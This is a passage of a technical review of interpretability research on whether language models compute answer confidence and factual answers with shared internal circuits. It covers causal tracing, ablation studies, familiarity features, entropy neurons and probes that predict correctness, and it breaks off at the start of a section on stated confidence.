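Some of the agreement behind an R² of 0.6 could arise by chance. To find out how much, the team shuffled the measured answer probabilities among the locations and recalculated R², repeating this 1,000 times for each question. They shuffled only among locations of the same kind, such as MLP outputs, so that a general difference between kinds could not produce the result. The p-value is the share of shuffles that fit at least as well as the real data. In 403 of the 414 cases, p was below 0.05.

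Teplica and colleagues call this a "somewhat weak" version of their claim and warn against giving too much weight to the 0.05 threshold. The test compares the hypothesis with the possibility that the location of a restoration makes no difference, which few researchers would expect. Information about Badawi has to travel from his name to the end of the question to affect any output there, so every output that depends on the name will respond to restorations along some route between the two. A probe trained to report the number of letters in the name might also pass the test.

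The p-values also exaggerate the strength of the evidence because neighbouring locations have similar effects. The residual stream changes only gradually from layer to layer, so restoring it at layer 10 has nearly the same effect as restoring it at layer 11. Shuffling destroys this similarity, which makes the shuffled data look less orderly than the data from any real pair of outputs.

### Removing one layer at a time

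Causal tracing looks at single questions. To see whether the same components matter across a whole dataset, the team turned to zero-ablation. They replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP layer with zeros, let the model write complete answers, and compared the change in accuracy with the change in the average output of the probe. The prediction was

m_clean − m̂_ablated = |p_ablated − p_clean|.

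If accuracy and average confidence both start at 0.65, and removing a layer lowers confidence to 0.40, accuracy should also drop by 0.25, to 0.40. The vertical bars mean that accuracy should drop by the same amount if confidence instead rises to 0.90. The team chose this form because severe damage to a model sometimes raises the probe's output but rarely improves the model's answers.

That choice is defensible for a study of location, since a layer that disturbs the probe in either direction is evidently connected to it. But it also counts cases where the model becomes more confident as its accuracy falls as support for the hypothesis, and in those cases the probe would mislead anyone using it as a warning. The team therefore also tested the simpler prediction that accuracy after the ablation equals the probe's output. This prediction did better than chance in 27 of 38 combinations of model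 and dataset, so in those cases the probe tracked the damage to some extent.

The main prediction did better than chance (p < 0.05) in 36 of the 38 combinations. The table gives R² for each combination and marks the two that did not with an asterisk.

| Model | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | MMLU | ARC (Mercury) | ARC (other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
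| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.66 | 0.70 | −0.29 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.45 | −0.78 | −0.50 | 0.84 | 0.11* |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.35 | −0.81 | 0.24 | 0.20* | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.71 | −0.09 | −0.11 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.66 | not run | not run | 0.26 |

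Teplica and colleagues give the median as 0.33, but the values in their appendix, shown in the table, have a median of about 0.52. They do not explain the difference. Either way, the fit is moderate and varies widely between datasets. It is positive for every model on TriviaQA but ranges from −0.81 to 0.70 on WebQuestions.

The predictions for Llama 2 13B Chat on WebQuestions are worse than guessing the average, yet they pass the test with p below 0.0001. This can happen because shuffling changes only one part of R², the sum of the products of measured and predicted values. The test therefore detects whether measured and predicted values tend to rise and fall together, not whether the predicted sizes are right.

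For example, suppose that after four ablations the measured accuracies are 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.80, while the predictions are 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75. The first two predictions are far off, so R² is −0.42. But the predictions are in the right order, and none of the other 23 ways of arranging the measured values would fit as well, so the p-value is 1/24, or 0.04. The significant results for 36 of 38 combinations therefore show that layers which matter more for accuracy usually matter more for the probe, but not that one effect can be calculated from the other.

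### Removing random sets of layers

Large models often work around the loss of a single layer, which leaves little change to measure. The team therefore repeated the experiment with a method called COAR, short for component attribution via regression. In each of 2,000 trials, every attention layer and MLP layer had a 20% chance of removal. A model with 32 blocks has 64 such components, so it lost about 13 of them at a time. Linear regression then estimated how much each component contributed to the result:

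m ≈ b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … ,

where aᵢ is 1 if component *i* is missing and 0 otherwise. The coefficient wᵢ is the expected change in accuracy from removing component *i*. A second regression gives the coefficients for the probe's output. Under the hypothesis, components with a large coefficient for accuracy should also have a large one for confidence.

The correlation was better than chance in 31 of 32 combinations of model and dataset (the team left out MMLU to save computing time), but it was weak in most of them. R² between the two sets of coefficients ranged from 0.06 to 0.53, with a median of 0.20, so a component's importance for confidence typically accounted for about a fifth of the variation in its importance for accuracy.

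Part of this weakness may come from noise. In all but one combination, the regression explained less than a quarter of the variation in accuracy, perhaps because a model that has lost 13 components seldom answers anything correctly. It explained more of the variation in the probe's output, between 18% and 78%. The two ablation methods also give different results for where sharing is strongest. The highest R² with COAR is 0.53, for Llama 2 13B on WebQuestions, but that combination has one of the lowest values in the single-layer experiment.

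### Arithmetic

The datasets mostly test recall, so the team also ran a smaller test on arithmetic. They gave four of the models problems with two-, three- and four-digit numbers, split equally among addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and removed one layer at a time. The result was significant in 11 of 12 cases. The fit again varied widely, from an R² of 0.84 for Llama 2 7B on three-digit problems to −0.70 for Llama 3 8B on four-digit ones. The effect of the ablations is therefore not limited to stored facts. This is consistent with the hypothesis as a general account of how models handle uncertainty, but it would also be expected if the ablations mainly detect layers that every task needs.

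### Where the answer and the confidence part ways

The clearest mismatch appears when the answer is already in the question. For "What is the owner of Google Street View?", restoring the "Google" token raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the correct answer, "Google", below its level in the corrupted run. Teplica and colleagues saw this in many such questions. They suggest that the model has components that stop it from copying words from the prompt, similar to heads that other researchers have found in GPT-2 Small. If so, these components belong to the answer circuit but not the confidence circuit.

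Another difference is that information about the answer and information about uncertainty often reached the end of the question through attention heads in different layers. The team regards this as a small discrepancy and concludes that the probe draws directly on the answering circuits. The model may instead retrieve a fact once and then send two products of the retrieval to the last token by separate routes, which would correspond to common machinery with separate outputs.

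Interventions also generally changed the probe's output more than they changed the answer. The researchers attribute the imperfect fit partly to this difference in sensitivity and partly to real differences between the circuits. They trained the probe on an undamaged network, so it may respond erratically to states that occur only in damaged ones. But some components might also serve confidence alone, and damage to those would produce the same pattern.

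The most important gap is that the test excluded confidently wrong answers. In the paper's illustration, both models gave the correct token almost no probability when asked which instrument the jazz musician Terence Blanchard plays, although the probe was confident. The team dropped such cases because it is impossible to find the components that support a correct answer when the model doesn't give one. The same rule also removed questions on which a model was merely unsure, and it excluded 386 of the 800 combinations in total. The team could have traced the probability of the answer the model preferred instead. They remark that in these cases the probe may be following the path of the most probable token even when that token is wrong, which suggests that this would have been worth doing.

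Later research makes the remark more plausible. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models, each with a linear probe, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Near the training data, the predictions followed accuracy. On more distant topics they mostly followed consistency, which is how strongly the model favours a single option:

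consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where *H* is the entropy (the spread) of the probabilities over the M options. If a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, consistency is 0.88. If the favoured option is wrong, accuracy is 0.01.

Yax and colleagues tested the confidence of one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical topics outside the training set. Confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and it was far too high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, where the test questions were closer to the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. Teplica and colleagues traced CounterFact questions with a probe trained on TriviaQA. If that probe also relied on consistency outside its training data, it was measuring how firmly the model had settled on an answer. That measure would share circuits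 with the answer almost by definition, and it would not help when the model settles firmly on a wrong answer.

### What the probe reads

Teplica and colleagues use the probe as a stand-in for the model's own confidence and leave stated confidence to later research. The difference between the two can be large. In experiments by Yax and colleagues, the models' stated estimates had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy before training. After training, the probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, but this training also adjusted the networks, so the result doesn't show what a probe alone could have read from them. When Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B at the answer-start position, where a P(IK) probe takes its reading, the model's stated confidence did not change.

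A probe may also predict success from the question alone, without detecting anything about the model's attempt to answer it. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) estimates how much of such a prediction comes from the question, and concludes that the model's own awareness contributes substantially less than earlier research had reported. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained two models with about 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, to predict both their own correctness and each other's. The strength of the predicting model mattered more than whether it was judging itself, and the researchers found little sign of private self-knowledge even after they removed the answers. The matter is still in dispute, and *Masked by Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides, including a finding that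 simple linear readouts of the residual stream can predict whether a model will recall a fact.

A familiarity signal would pass the tracing experiment. Suppose the probe responds only to how often Badawi's name occurred in the training data. Zeroing the name would remove both that signal and the answer, and restoring it would bring both back. The answer and the confidence would then depend on the same tokens and follow a similar route through the model, even though the probe could not detect whether the retrieval succeeded.

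A more basic doubt is that agreement under ablation is evidently possible without a good confidence signal. On the Mercury part of ARC, the probe for Llama 2 13B had a balanced accuracy of 0.501, so it was practically at chance in sorting questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. Yet its output followed the average damage to the model very well, with an R² of 0.84, one of the best fits in the ablation table. Balanced accuracy depends on a cut-off, so the probe may still have ranked the questions somewhat better than chance, but it carried little usable information about individual questions.

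Teplica and colleagues call their proposed mechanism "uncertainty introspection", but researchers now often use "introspection" more strictly. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) require a model's report to be accurate, grounded in the model's internal state, reached by an internal route, and more than a direct translation of that state into an answer. They also cite critics who require a second-order process that researchers can separate from the first-order one. An outside classifier's reading cannot meet these criteria, because the model has reported nothing.

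### Two readings of one vector

Some of the sharing was built into the design, because the probe reads the same vector **h** that determines the model's first answer token. Liang and colleagues describe token probabilities as a readout of the residual stream and rank the hidden state as more informative than the probabilities. A probe on the last layer can therefore use any information that affects the model's choice of first token.

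At some locations in the tracing experiment, the answer and the probe agree, and so fit the formula, whatever the circuits look like. Restoring the output of the last layer at the last token gives both the same input they had in the clean run, so both must return to their clean values. Restoring a token that comes before the name has no effect on either, because the causal mask kept the corruption from reaching that token. The plots for the Badawi question include one such token, the "of" before his name.

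The experiment could still have produced evidence against the hypothesis. The probe reads **h** along a single direction, so a component that wrote only along that direction could have changed the confidence estimate with little effect on the answer. If most of the important locations had worked this way, the fit would have been poor. The high R² values are therefore some evidence for the hypothesis at the layers and positions between the name and the last token, where the design did not force the two outputs to agree.

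The experiment can hardly detect a separate circuit that post-processes signals from the answering circuits, which is one of the alternatives the researchers set out to exclude. Such a circuit would depend on everything upstream of it, so damage to the retrieval of the fact would disturb both the answer and the confidence. Only damage to the post-processing circuit itself would reveal it, by changing the confidence but not the answer. A probe that is more sensitive than the answer to many interventions is compatible with such a circuit.

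### General damage

The researchers acknowledge that removing some layers ruins the model's language. Even a few such layers could produce an impressive fit. For example, a model with 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers might normally answer 65% of questions correctly. Removing either of two MLP layers might bring both accuracy and confidence to zero, while removing any other layer shifts accuracy by about 0.02 up or down and leaves the probe at 0.65. The formula would then predict nothing about 62 of the 64 layers, yet R² would be 0.97. The permutation test wouldn't catch the problem, because only one shuffle in 496 puts both of those MLP layers in the right place.

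Comparing the answer with an unrelated output would have helped measure this effect, but Teplica and colleagues did not do this. They say the difficulty would be avoided by causal scrubbing, a stricter way of replacing activations that needs more compute. Their tracing experiment is less exposed to the difficulty because it removes the name and restores activations from a run with the name intact, without removing any layers.

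A layer's importance under ablation can also differ from the amount of information it carries about the question. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compares ways of ranking the 24 attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 Small on factual recall. The first MLP layer ranked ninth under zero-ablation but first under a method that swaps activations between prompts. It ranked first there because it responds strongly to which relation a prompt expresses, such as "is a citizen of" or "performs". Removing a layer may therefore affect two outputs similarly even if they use different information from it, and removing a layer that carries much of the information may have little effect.

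### Layers, heads and features

If one head in an attention layer carries the answer and another carries the confidence, the layer will look like a shared component in an experiment on whole layers. This is a realistic possibility. Zou and colleagues planted an artificial signal at one of ten positions in a prompt and asked the model to report where it was. In each of three models, one or two heads in a single layer had the most influence on which position the model named, while most heads had almost no effect. Groups of heads in earlier layers influenced whether the model reported anything at all. Removing whole layers would have made these differences between heads much harder to see.

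No one seems to have published a direct replication of the study with finer units. The closest later experiment is by Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite each of a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

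The team sorted the answers by whether they were right and by the entropy of the probabilities over the four options. They treated the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and ignored the rest. They called a feature an uncertainty feature if it was more active for uncertain right answers than for confident right ones, and an incorrectness feature if it was more active for confident wrong answers than for confident right ones. They classed features that met both conditions as mixed. Llama had 700 uncertainty features, 255 incorrectness features and 102 mixed ones.

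Switching off different types of feature had very different effects. Removing a single uncertainty feature lowered accuracy by up to 10.2 percentage points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma. Of the 137 incorrectness features tested in Llama, 68% left accuracy almost unchanged when removed. Removing 55 selected mixed features raised accuracy slightly, from 61.9% to 63.0%, and cut average entropy by three quarters, from 0.824 to 0.205. Removing 55 random features changed almost nothing.

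Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model. This does not directly contradict the shared circuits hypothesis, because the two studies compare different things. An incorrectness feature reflects an error and need not help produce an answer. Their finding that some uncertainty features are necessary for accuracy is more relevant to the hypothesis, and it is what shared circuits would predict. But it is weak support, because uncertainty here means the spread of the answer probabilities, and a feature that shapes those probabilities is likely to affect which answer is most probable.

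The inactive features are more of a problem for the hypothesis. If a network contains signals that track its errors but don't affect its answers, a P(IK) probe could in principle use them, and so draw on something outside the answer circuit. It's doubtful that they could contribute much, since classifiers trained on incorrectness features alone stayed near chance. By contrast, just three mixed features from one middle layer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.79, almost as well as the entropy of the final answer probabilities (0.81).

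The categories are also rather unstable. When the researchers divided the questions at the median instead of comparing the top and bottom quarters, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept their label, and most of the others moved to the mixed group. The researchers also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the labels are probably due to chance.

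### What the study establishes

Teplica and colleagues claimed in a preliminary version of the paper that the experiments "clearly demonstrate" a common origin of uncertainty and factual accuracy. In the abstract of the conference version, they wrote of "strong evidence". In its discussion, they described the components as "largely, albeit not entirely, the same", which is the closest of the three to the data.

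The tracing results are the firmest evidence. In eight models from two companies, information about the subject of a question mostly passed through the same layers and token positions on its way to the answer and to the probe. A confidence estimate based only on the form of the question, such as how well the model usually does on questions about religion, would not respond to the person's name in this way. The models also probably don't use unrelated routes to look up the subject for the answer and for the confidence. In the ablations, layers with a large effect on accuracy tended to have a large effect on the probe, but with so much variation that the two sets of components can't be identical.

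These conclusions apply to readings taken from the network with a trained probe at the last token of the question, on questions the model had some chance of answering correctly. The results are equally consistent with a direct readout of the answer's strength and with a single retrieval that feeds separate outputs for the answer and the confidence. They leave open whether the model later checks its finished answer, because the readings were taken before it had written any of it.

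## Parts of a model that change confidence without supplying the answer

Researchers have found signals in several language models that register only how familiar a name is. These signals influence whether a model answers or declines, while other components retrieve the fact. Such a signal would pass the tracing test of Teplica and colleagues, even though it contains no fact about the name. In the last layer, a few neurons make the token probabilities more or less extreme but rarely change which token is most likely.

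### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for a familiarity signal in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and had the models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

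They then recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name and used sparse autoencoders, the same tool as in the study by Patel and colleagues, to split it into features. Each feature received a score:

separation score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it.

For features that respond to known names, the subtraction is reversed. To find features that generalize, the team ranked each one by its lowest score across the four kinds of name. A feature that scored 0.75 for players and 0.30 for cities would be ranked on a score of 0.30 or lower. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens. The highest-scoring features were in the middle layers, and in Gemma 2 2B the scores stopped rising at about layer 9 of 26.

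The top "unknown" feature in that model responds to the made-up player Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men". The "unknown" features were also more active on 283 song titles from after the models' training cutoff, though the training data may have contained some of them.

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Without steering, it declined to answer some and invented answers to others. When they added the "unknown" direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message, the model declined almost every time. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly. The researchers also edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals became much rarer. The effects were weaker in the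 two larger models.

In one example, the unsteered model wrote that it had no access to the birth date of Wilson Brown, a person who doesn't exist. With the "known" direction added, it described him as a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994. Steering here made the model answer without giving it any knowledge, since there was no real birth date to supply. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline to give LeBron James's birthplace.

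The steering vectors had about twice the norm of the residual stream at those layers, so these results show what the direction can do, but not how much it does in normal use. The weight edit is better evidence of its normal effect because it adds nothing to the residual stream. The autoencoders came from the base model, before it was trained to decline questions, which suggests that later training connected refusal to an existing recognition signal.

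The same features also affect the retrieval of facts. In Gemma 2 2B, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads move facts from there to the end of the prompt. Two of these later heads, in layers 18 and 20, attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention to a name, even a known one, and adding the "known" direction increased it. The "unknown" direction can therefore make a fact harder to retrieve and a refusal more likely.

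Refusal is only an indirect sign of confidence. Ferrando and colleagues came closest to measuring stated confidence when they asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given film, player, city or song, with "yes" or "no" as the answer. Without steering, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering shifted the balance between the two answers as expected, but they describe the effect as slight. The direction they used for steering had much less influence on the model's reports about its own knowledge than on refusals, which it could produce almost every time.

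### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Their method approximates the MLP layers with 30 million features that are easier to interpret. It then produces an attribution graph for a single prompt, a diagram of how the features influenced one another as the model produced one output token.

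When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. In the attribution graph, features related to sport promoted the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology more strongly. Features that respond to nearly any prompt in the chat format activated this group, so refusal appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names added to the effect. Without the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

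When the question was about Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated features for known entities and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. On this account, the model declines to answer unless it recognizes the name.

The team tested the account by changing features in the model. Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made the model name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it answer with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of the sport.

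The most useful case for studying confidence is an error the model made without any intervention. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less familiar name and one of the researchers on the team. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" group. When the team suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper. Recognizing the name had apparently suppressed the refusal even though the model had no correct title to give.

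Attribution graphs alone can't establish this. Lindsey and colleagues treat them as hypotheses about the real model, because they describe an imperfect copy of it. The team got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the published cases a biased sample. Intervening on the model gives firmer evidence, but not every intervention had the expected effect. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Other interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which the team takes as a sign that it has found only part of the mechanism.

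The graphs also treat the original model's attention patterns as fixed, so they can't show whether recognition changes how strongly Haiku's attention heads attend to a name, the effect Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma. Still, two groups using different methods on models from different developers found the same basic link between recognition and refusal, which makes it more credible than either study would alone.

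Recognition can also support a false belief. According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, an informal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when the prompt is in Arabic. As in the Karpathy example, the model recognises the name but gets the fact wrong. Steering with the entity features still worked.

### Predicting success from the question alone

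If a network has a separate signal for familiar names, a probe that reads the network at the end of a question may detect only that signal, not how far the network has got in recalling the answer. The probe could also rely on a cruder signal, such as the difficulty of the topic.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, provide the most useful data on this. They studied six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model they averaged the activations at the last token of questions it went on to answer correctly, and did the same for questions it got wrong. The difference between the two averages is a vector **w**, and the score of a new question is

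score = (**h** − **m**)·**w** / |**w**|,

where **h** is its activation and **m** is the midpoint between the averages. The team found **w** from trivia questions and tested it on other datasets.

They compared it with a classifier trained on the same record of right and wrong answers. This classifier had no access to the network and received only a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. They also asked each model to state its confidence. The table shows the median AUROC across the six models.

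| Questions | Probe | Text-only classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Countries of cities | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

On trivia, the text-only classifier did better than the probe for five of the six models. The wording of a question is therefore enough to produce a good score on the kind of question used in training, so such a score is no evidence that a probe detects anything about the model's own knowledge.

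The results for cities are harder to explain by topic. Every question in that dataset asks which country a city is in, so a probe that tracked only accuracy by topic would have an AUROC of about 0.5. The probe reached 0.84 or more in five of the six models, so it must have used something about the individual city.

That still leaves open whether it detected a successful recall or a familiar name. Some examples from Mistral 7B point to familiarity. Among the questions about birth years that the model answered correctly, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, while the actor Jim Carter had one of the lowest. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers concerned A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, whose birth year the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882. As with Karpathy, a wrong answer about a famous person had a high score. These examples are the extremes of one dataset,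 so they don't show how common the problem is.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask several questions about the same name, some that the model can answer and some that it can't. A familiarity signal would be the same for all of them, so any remaining ability to predict errors would have to come from the recall of each particular fact. The test would also have to control for the kind of fact, because birth years are generally harder than nationalities.

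Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers, excluding questions the model declined. In Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B, one feature at the end of the prompt predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activates on phrases about missing information, such as "for reasons unknown". Since the model had attempted all the questions, the feature contains some information beyond the decision to answer. But the right and wrong answers involved different names, so the model's familiarity with those names could still explain the result.

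Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues probed replied "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt called for an answer. These questions got even lower probe scores than those the models got wrong, and the team suggests that the probe's direction may represent confidence. If so, the models' stated confidence reflects little of it, since it was less accurate than the probe for every model on all four factual datasets.

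The direction from trivia also predicted success, to varying degrees, on the other factual questions and on simple arithmetic. The team takes this as evidence of a general direction for factual correctness. It did not work on the mathematical word problems, where no method predicted success well. The researchers also derived a separate direction from each of the smaller datasets, and most of these were nearly perpendicular to one another, except those for cities and notable people. Some of these narrower directions probably reflect cues specific to one kind of question.

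Success can be predictable in advance on longer tasks too. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe at the last prompt token predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests on 444 programming tasks. It reached an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a prediction from prompt length. But length is a weak measure of difficulty, since a short problem can be very hard, and a network that registers which algorithm a problem needs would already contain much of the information the probe requires. The tasks don't depend on recalling a stored fact, so the result extends the finding about prediction but provides little evidence about recall.

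The evidence from individual cities suggests that topic difficulty is not the whole explanation. Familiarity with a name would explain this evidence at least as well as a signal from the recall itself.

### Neurons that flatten the probabilities

The entity features act before the model has retrieved a fact. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied a group of neurons in the last MLP layer, where the network has almost finished computing its next-token prediction. Earlier researchers had named these entropy neurons because they change how spread out the token probabilities are but have little effect on how the tokens rank.

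These neurons depend on a step between the last block and the final matrix that produces the logits. The network first normalises its final state:

normalised state = (state − mean of its entries) / standard deviation of its entries.

The divisor grows with the length of the vector. If something makes the state longer, normalisation shrinks everything in it.

The final matrix in GPT-2 Small, which turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, also has about a dozen input directions that have almost no effect on the logits. This model's entropy neurons have unusually large output weights and write almost exclusively along those directions. Their output barely affects any token's logit directly, but it makes the state vector longer. Normalisation then shrinks the part of the vector that does affect the logits, so the logits move closer together.

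For example, suppose that the final state has a length of 3 and gives three candidate tokens logits of 5, 3 and 0. The softmax function turns these into probabilities of 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. An entropy neuron then adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to the state, in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to zero. The length of the state rises to √(3² + 4²) = 5, so after normalisation the original signal is three fifths as large as before. The logits become 3, 1.8 and 0, and the probabilities become 74.0%, 22.3% and 3.7%. The order stays the same, but the model is less confident in its first choice, as it would be at a higher temperature setting. If the neuron becomes less active, the probabilities sharpen again.

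To check this explanation, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in the model's prediction error, once with normalisation working as usual and once with its divisor held constant. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, holding the divisor constant made no significant difference. For the six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia and Gemma models, where these neurons are therefore much less of a pure confidence control.

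GPT-2 Small becomes very confident when a passage repeats. The researchers gave it passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, and during the repeat they capped the strongest entropy neuron's activation at its average from the first copy. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, and by up to 20% with repeated phrases from ordinary web text. The neuron normally makes correct predictions slightly worse and prevents very large errors when the model is confidently wrong. Any flattening of the probabilities would do both, so this is not evidence that the neuron detects mistakes.

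The entropy neuron's input comes partly from the components that make the prediction. These include induction heads, which are attention heads that find the earlier copy of a passage and promote the token that followed. Disabling the most important induction head reduced the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. But the activation stayed at about 8 when the researchers replaced the head's output with its average output during repetition, which retains no information about the specific token. The neuron apparently responds to a general signal that the text is repeating, not to the token the head has found. The same head thus contributes to both the prediction and the confidence, through signals that the researchers could partly separate.

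Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move the probabilities towards each token's overall frequency in the training text, which a model's predictions tend to approach when it is uncertain. These neurons act on the logits directly, so they can more easily change the ranking of the tokens.

Later research suggests that entropy neurons can occasionally affect the answer too. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models prompts that contradict what they had learned, such as a statement that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, followed by the start of the same sentence. In Microsoft's Phi-1.5, setting 12 entropy neurons to their average values changed that answer from "English" to "Japanese". Such changes were rare, and 99.5% of the answers that had matched the model's learned knowledge still did. The largest shift was among answers that had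 matched neither the learned knowledge nor the prompt. Of these, 2.5% moved to the claim in the prompt, compared with 0.3% after removing random neurons. For Llama 3 8B, Tighidet and colleagues report a shift of 6.2%.

The models in this experiment always chose the most probable token. Rescaling the logits doesn't change which token is most probable, so the neurons must have some direct effect on particular tokens. The result is less secure in Mistral 7B and Pythia 1.4B, where 7% to 9% of random sets of neurons had at least as large an effect. In Llama 3 8B, neurons with the other properties of entropy neurons have relatively small output weights, so large weights don't reliably identify entropy neurons.

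Neither study of entropy neurons measured confidence in answers to questions, but the architecture limits how these neurons can affect stated confidence. No attention head receives the output of the last MLP layer, so when an entropy neuron in that layer is active at the answer-start position, it affects only the probabilities of the first answer token. Its activity there can lower that token's log-probability, but if the written answer stays the same, it cannot change a confidence rating that the model gives later.

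### Why a gate is not a second system

The entity features work like a gate between a question and an attempt to answer it, so they affect both the answer and the confidence. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown" direction, the model declined more often and the heads that retrieve facts attended less to the name. Damage to the layers that produce this signal could therefore both reduce accuracy and shift a P(IK) probe's output, even though the signal doesn't contain the answer. Teplica and colleagues found that damage to many layers had both effects.

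The Gemma results don't quite exclude a direct readout of the answer's strength. The "known" direction makes the retrieval heads attend more to a name, which could strengthen a guess about Wilson Brown until it outweighs a refusal. Researchers could test this by steering along that direction while holding the attention patterns at their normal values. If refusals still changed, the gate would have to influence them by a route that doesn't depend on those heads. The graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest such a route exists, because the "can't answer" features promote an apology while other features promote a sport.

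Refusals also depend on training as well as confidence. Developers train chat models to decline some questions, and stricter training could make a model decline more often even if its recognition signal stayed the same. A change in refusals may therefore come from a change in the estimate of the model's knowledge or in the certainty required before it answers. Steering an entity feature is more likely to affect the estimate, while intervening on the "can't answer" features could change only the decision to refuse.

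Entropy neurons are better evidence that confidence is separate from the answer at the output, because most answers stay the same when researchers disable them. But their activity depends on earlier components, including attention heads that help choose the answer. The combined evidence fits shared components with partly separate outputs better than two independent systems.

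## When and where a stated confidence is computed

Familiarity features and entropy neurons act while a model is choosing its answer. When a user asks how sure it is, the model writes a confidence figure only after processing more tokens. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced how Gemma 3 27B produces this figure.

The first of the team's two questions was when the model computes its confidence. It may do so only when asked for a rating, by looking back at the question and answer from the rating position, which the team calls the just-in-time hypothesis. Or it may form an estimate while answering and store it for later use, which they call cached retrieval.

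The second question is whether the rating is a readout of token probabilities or a broader judgement of how well the answer fits the question. Answering one question does not settle the other, since a network could store a copy of the answer's probability or compute a broader judgement when asked for a rating. A stored estimate could come from the answer circuit or from a separate circuit that runs straight after it.

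### The prompt as a line of positions

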